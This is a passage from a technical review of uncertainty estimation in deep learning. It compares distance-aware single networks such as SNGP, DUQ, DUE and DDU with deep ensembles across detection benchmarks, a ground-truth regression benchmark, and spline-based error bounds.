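$$K_k(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_kh(x)-e_k\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $W_k$ is a learned matrix and $s$ sets the scale. The scores don't have to sum to one, so an input three units of $s$ or more from every centroid scores at most 0.011 for all classes. That amounts to an answer of "none of these", which softmax can't give. DUQ replaces spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty, which keeps the length of the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input close to 1. A gradient near zero would mean that the network ignores changes to the input. Ataei and colleagues point out that DUQ works only for classification and that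 a single centroid may describe a class poorly.

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) is the constrained form of deep kernel learning that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in their paper on feature collapse. Like SNGP, it uses spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process, but it approximates the process with inducing points, a limited number of learned locations that stand in for the whole training set. The uncertainty returns to its maximum away from these points, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow. However, if no inducing point lies near some group of training examples, the model can be too uncertain about similar inputs, which Ataei and colleagues consider a particular risk in high dimensions.

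Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax layer and uses high softmax entropy as a sign that an input is ambiguous between classes. It treats an input as unfamiliar if it has low density under the per-class Gaussians from the earlier test for collapse. DDU therefore assumes that the features of each class are roughly Gaussian.

| Method | Uncertainty comes from | Constraint on the feature map | Main risk |
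|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Gaussian process with random Fourier features | Spectral normalisation | Uncertainty vanishes with very large datasets |
| DUQ | Distance to the nearest class centroid | Gradient penalty | One centroid per class is too few |
| DUE | Gaussian process with inducing points | Spectral normalisation | Points miss part of the data |
| DDU | Density of one Gaussian per class | Spectral normalisation | Features aren't Gaussian |

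### Detection results against ensembles

Published comparisons suggest that one distance-aware network can match an ensemble at detecting images from a different dataset, with a fraction of the computation. Liu and colleagues describe SNGP as competitive with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a task of recognising what a chatbot's user wants. DDU's feature density in one Wide ResNet separated SVHN from CIFAR-100 better than the predictive entropy of five did. DUE's constrained models also detected SVHN more reliably than the disagreement among five VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10, but the comparison isn't fair because the networks differ. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU, DUQ and DUE as top-tier detectors in their survey.

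Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods under one protocol in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, deep ensembles were among the methods that clearly beat a single ResNet-50 at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs as unfamiliar. DUQ came close to ensembles on another task, choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label next. But most of the ensembles' advantage there came from being better classifiers, since they did well even when the images were chosen at random.

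Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, tested SNGP on microscope images but didn't include an ensemble. They trained ResNet-18s on one dataset and tried to detect images from other datasets by the models' low confidence. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | SNGP |
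|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 |
| White blood cells | Bowel tissue (2018 set) | 0.394 | 0.998 |
| White blood cells | White blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Amyloid plaques | White blood cells (set used for training above) | 0.710 | 0.905 |
| Amyloid plaques | Amyloid plaques, another study | 0.464 | 0.448 |

The ordinary network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, and SNGP corrected this completely. SNGP was 0.3 percentage points less accurate on blood cells and took about 12% longer per image.

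The rows with the same task are harder to judge. SNGP flagged nearly all blood cells from another laboratory but none of the plaques from another study. Meleti and Nirschl attribute the plaque result to the similarity of the two datasets, which share their class labels. The low AUROC on the plaques does no harm if the network classifies them correctly, and the high AUROC on the blood cells causes needless alarms if it classifies those correctly. Meleti and Nirschl report accuracy only on the training datasets, so it is unknown whether the network does either.

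Good OOD detection also doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the model is right. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) cites Postels and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that single-network methods of this kind can detect OOD inputs about as well as competing methods and still be poorly calibrated under distribution shift. For example, a model that gives 0.99 confidence to every familiar image and 0.95 to every shifted one has a perfect AUROC for telling them apart, but if it gets only 60% of the shifted images right, its confidence on them is far too high.

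### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Nobody knows the right size of an uncertainty estimate on real data, so detection tests can't check it. Wizgall and colleagues built regression tasks where it can be computed. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables and replaced the outcomes with values from random functions drawn from a known distribution, plus known noise. Given a training sample, they could then work out which functions remained plausible and how wrong a model's prediction was likely to be.

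Their target, which they call posterior excess risk, is the expected squared error of the prediction over the plausible functions, excluding noise. Suppose that at some input the plausible functions give 0 or 2 with equal probability, and every member of an ensemble predicts 3. The functions' values have mean 1 and variance 1, and the prediction is 2 away from that mean, so the excess risk is $1+2^2=5$, even though the members' disagreement is zero.

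One study compared 17 methods on 312 tasks by the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP was among the two best methods at 0.65, while deep kernel learning, whose feature map is unconstrained, reached 0.38. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, because the two methods also approximate the Gaussian process differently. Every method's estimates tracked the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the full excess risk, and none accounted well for the model's own bias.

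To test spectral normalisation separately, Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight neural-network methods and retuned them. As a control, they did the same with strong weight decay, to check whether any kind of regularisation would help. Spectral normalisation improved a measure of local distance preservation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by 0.01.

Spectral normalisation helped the four methods that take their epistemic uncertainty from the features of one network, raising the correlation between that uncertainty and the excess risk by 0.10 to 0.11. Weight decay gave at most half of this gain. For two of the four, which use Laplace approximations, the gain came through distance preservation and was larger in deeper networks. Spectral normalisation made no difference to ensembles or dropout, where the uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions, so it isn't an easy fix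 for ensemble members that agree too much, at least on these tasks. The tasks were all regression, and the networks had at most four residual blocks.

Another test shows where ensembles keep an advantage. The researchers trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines and used its epistemic uncertainty to detect red wines. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data.

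| Score | AUROC, all red wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Distance from the training data, adjusted for correlations | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Most red wines are far from the white ones, so distance alone detects them. After matching, the trained classifier shows that the red wines still differ in how their measurements combine. The ensemble's members disagreed more on these wines, while SNGP's uncertainty hardly changed. The ensemble's AUROC of 0.666 is modest, but it was higher than that of every other method in the comparison, including the Gaussian processes.

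### Guaranteed error bounds from splines

A few researchers go further and try to bound the error itself. Spline networks make this easier, because they replace the fixed activation functions with learned curves made of polynomial pieces, joined at points called knots. If the knots are training inputs, classical results limit how far a curve can stray from the true function between them. For a straight-line piece between knots $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

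$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)|\le\frac L2(x-\tau_1)(\tau_2-x),$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature (second derivative) of the true function. With knots at 0 and 2 and $L=1$, the bound is zero at the knots and 0.5 halfway between them.

Ataei and colleagues combine splines with ordinary layers that use spectral normalisation, and carry such bounds through the whole network. They report that the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1% in an experiment on safely controlling several moving agents. On real regression data, the true values never fell outside the bounds. But the guarantee requires knowing in advance how fast the true function can change, which the training data can't determine. If $L$ is actually 4 in the example, the error halfway between the knots could be 2, while the bound would still be 0.5.

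The bounds can also fail to track distance when the input has more than one dimension. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, describe this flaw in their earlier method, DAREK, which treats each coordinate separately and adds up the bounds. With knots at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the part of the bound for the first coordinate is zero at $-1$ and 1, and the part for the second is zero at 0 and 2. The sum is therefore also zero at $(-1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, where there may be no data. In general, $m$ knots in $n$ dimensions produce $m^n$ points where the bound is zero, only $m of which are actual knots.

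The remedy does not change the network. Outside a small box around the nearest real knot, the reported uncertainty is the larger of the original bound and a value that rises in proportion to the distance from that knot. The result is never lower than the original bound, so it remains valid if the original was. But the rising value isn't itself an error bound, so the reported uncertainty may be much larger than necessary.

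Distance awareness is measured by how often the uncertainty rises in the direction away from the nearest knot. The remedy raised this rate from 84–87% to more than 99% on a two-dimensional problem, and from about 96% to 98–99.9% on a task of locating faces from 100 image features. Ensembles of spline networks scored 45–53%, about chance level.

The ensembles' score is weaker evidence against them than it appears. In the two-dimensional problem, the 1,000 training points were spread evenly over the whole square, but only five of them served as knots. A test point far from all five knots could still be right next to training data, where low uncertainty is appropriate. The measure tests whether uncertainty follows distance from the knots, which is how DAREK defines it, and it provides little information about how ensembles behave outside the training region.

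### Distance between photographs and sentences

Distance between inputs has a fairly clear meaning for a table of measurements once the columns are on comparable scales, but often not for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Brightening all of them by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 2.8. Turning eight black pixels white moves it equally far, and can be enough to turn a thin 5 into a 6. If a feature map has a strict lower bound on how much it can shrink distances, its output must change in both cases, although a good classifier should ignore the brightening.

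Liu and colleagues argue that the two-sided condition nevertheless favours meaningful distances. The upper bound makes the features insensitive to small, meaningless changes in the pixels, and the lower bound keeps them from ignoring changes in content. They define distance on the data manifold with a metric that reflects meaning. For sentences, this metric would measure similarity of meaning rather than the number of edited words, so "Will it rain today?" and "Do I need an umbrella this afternoon?" would be close even though they share no words.

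Spectral normalisation does not take this metric into account. The inequality for residual blocks holds for ordinary distance between input vectors, so it applies equally to changes of lighting and changes of content. If the bound is loose, training on labels can determine which differences the network keeps, but it can also discard those that would identify an unfamiliar image. A tight bound would prevent this, but it would also make the network keep irrelevant differences.

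So these methods probably work on images more because of what the network happens to retain than because of the guarantee. That would explain why the architecture mattered more than spectral normalisation in the earlier tests. Feature distance can be a useful signal even where pixel distance isn't meaningful.

### Differences that one network can't represent

A single distance-aware network has only one feature map, so its uncertainty covers how the last layer should use those features, but not whether different features would fit the data equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg find that methods exploring several separate solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, and these methods are all ensembles of full networks.

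In the earlier example with two conflicting features, class A has examples at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, class B has one at $(-1,0)$, and the input $(1,0)$ matches A on the simple feature and B on the complex one. Suppose the feature map keeps both coordinates and multiplies them by a constant. Suppose also that the last layer uses SNGP's similarity and has a logit difference of 5 in favour of the correct class at each training point. Before the adjustment for variance, the probability of A at $(1,0)$ is as follows.

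| Scale of the features | Probability of A at $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.53 |

All three networks fit the training points equally well. At scale 1, the network is as confident as the ensemble whose members all rely on the simple feature, because $(1,0)$ lies between two examples of A that are close together relative to that scale. If some members of an ensemble had learned the complex feature, its members would disagree strongly on this input at any scale.

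Distance awareness and ensembling can therefore detect different inputs, as in the test with matched wines, and they can be combined. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that SNGP and deep ensembles have complementary benefits. In an ensemble of SNGP networks, when an input is far from every member's training features, all the predictions move towards an even split, which raises predictive entropy. Members that learned different features can still disagree about nearby inputs. But they can also agree confidently when the input is close to the same class in every member's features. For example, they would probably still mistake the letter I for a handwritten 1.
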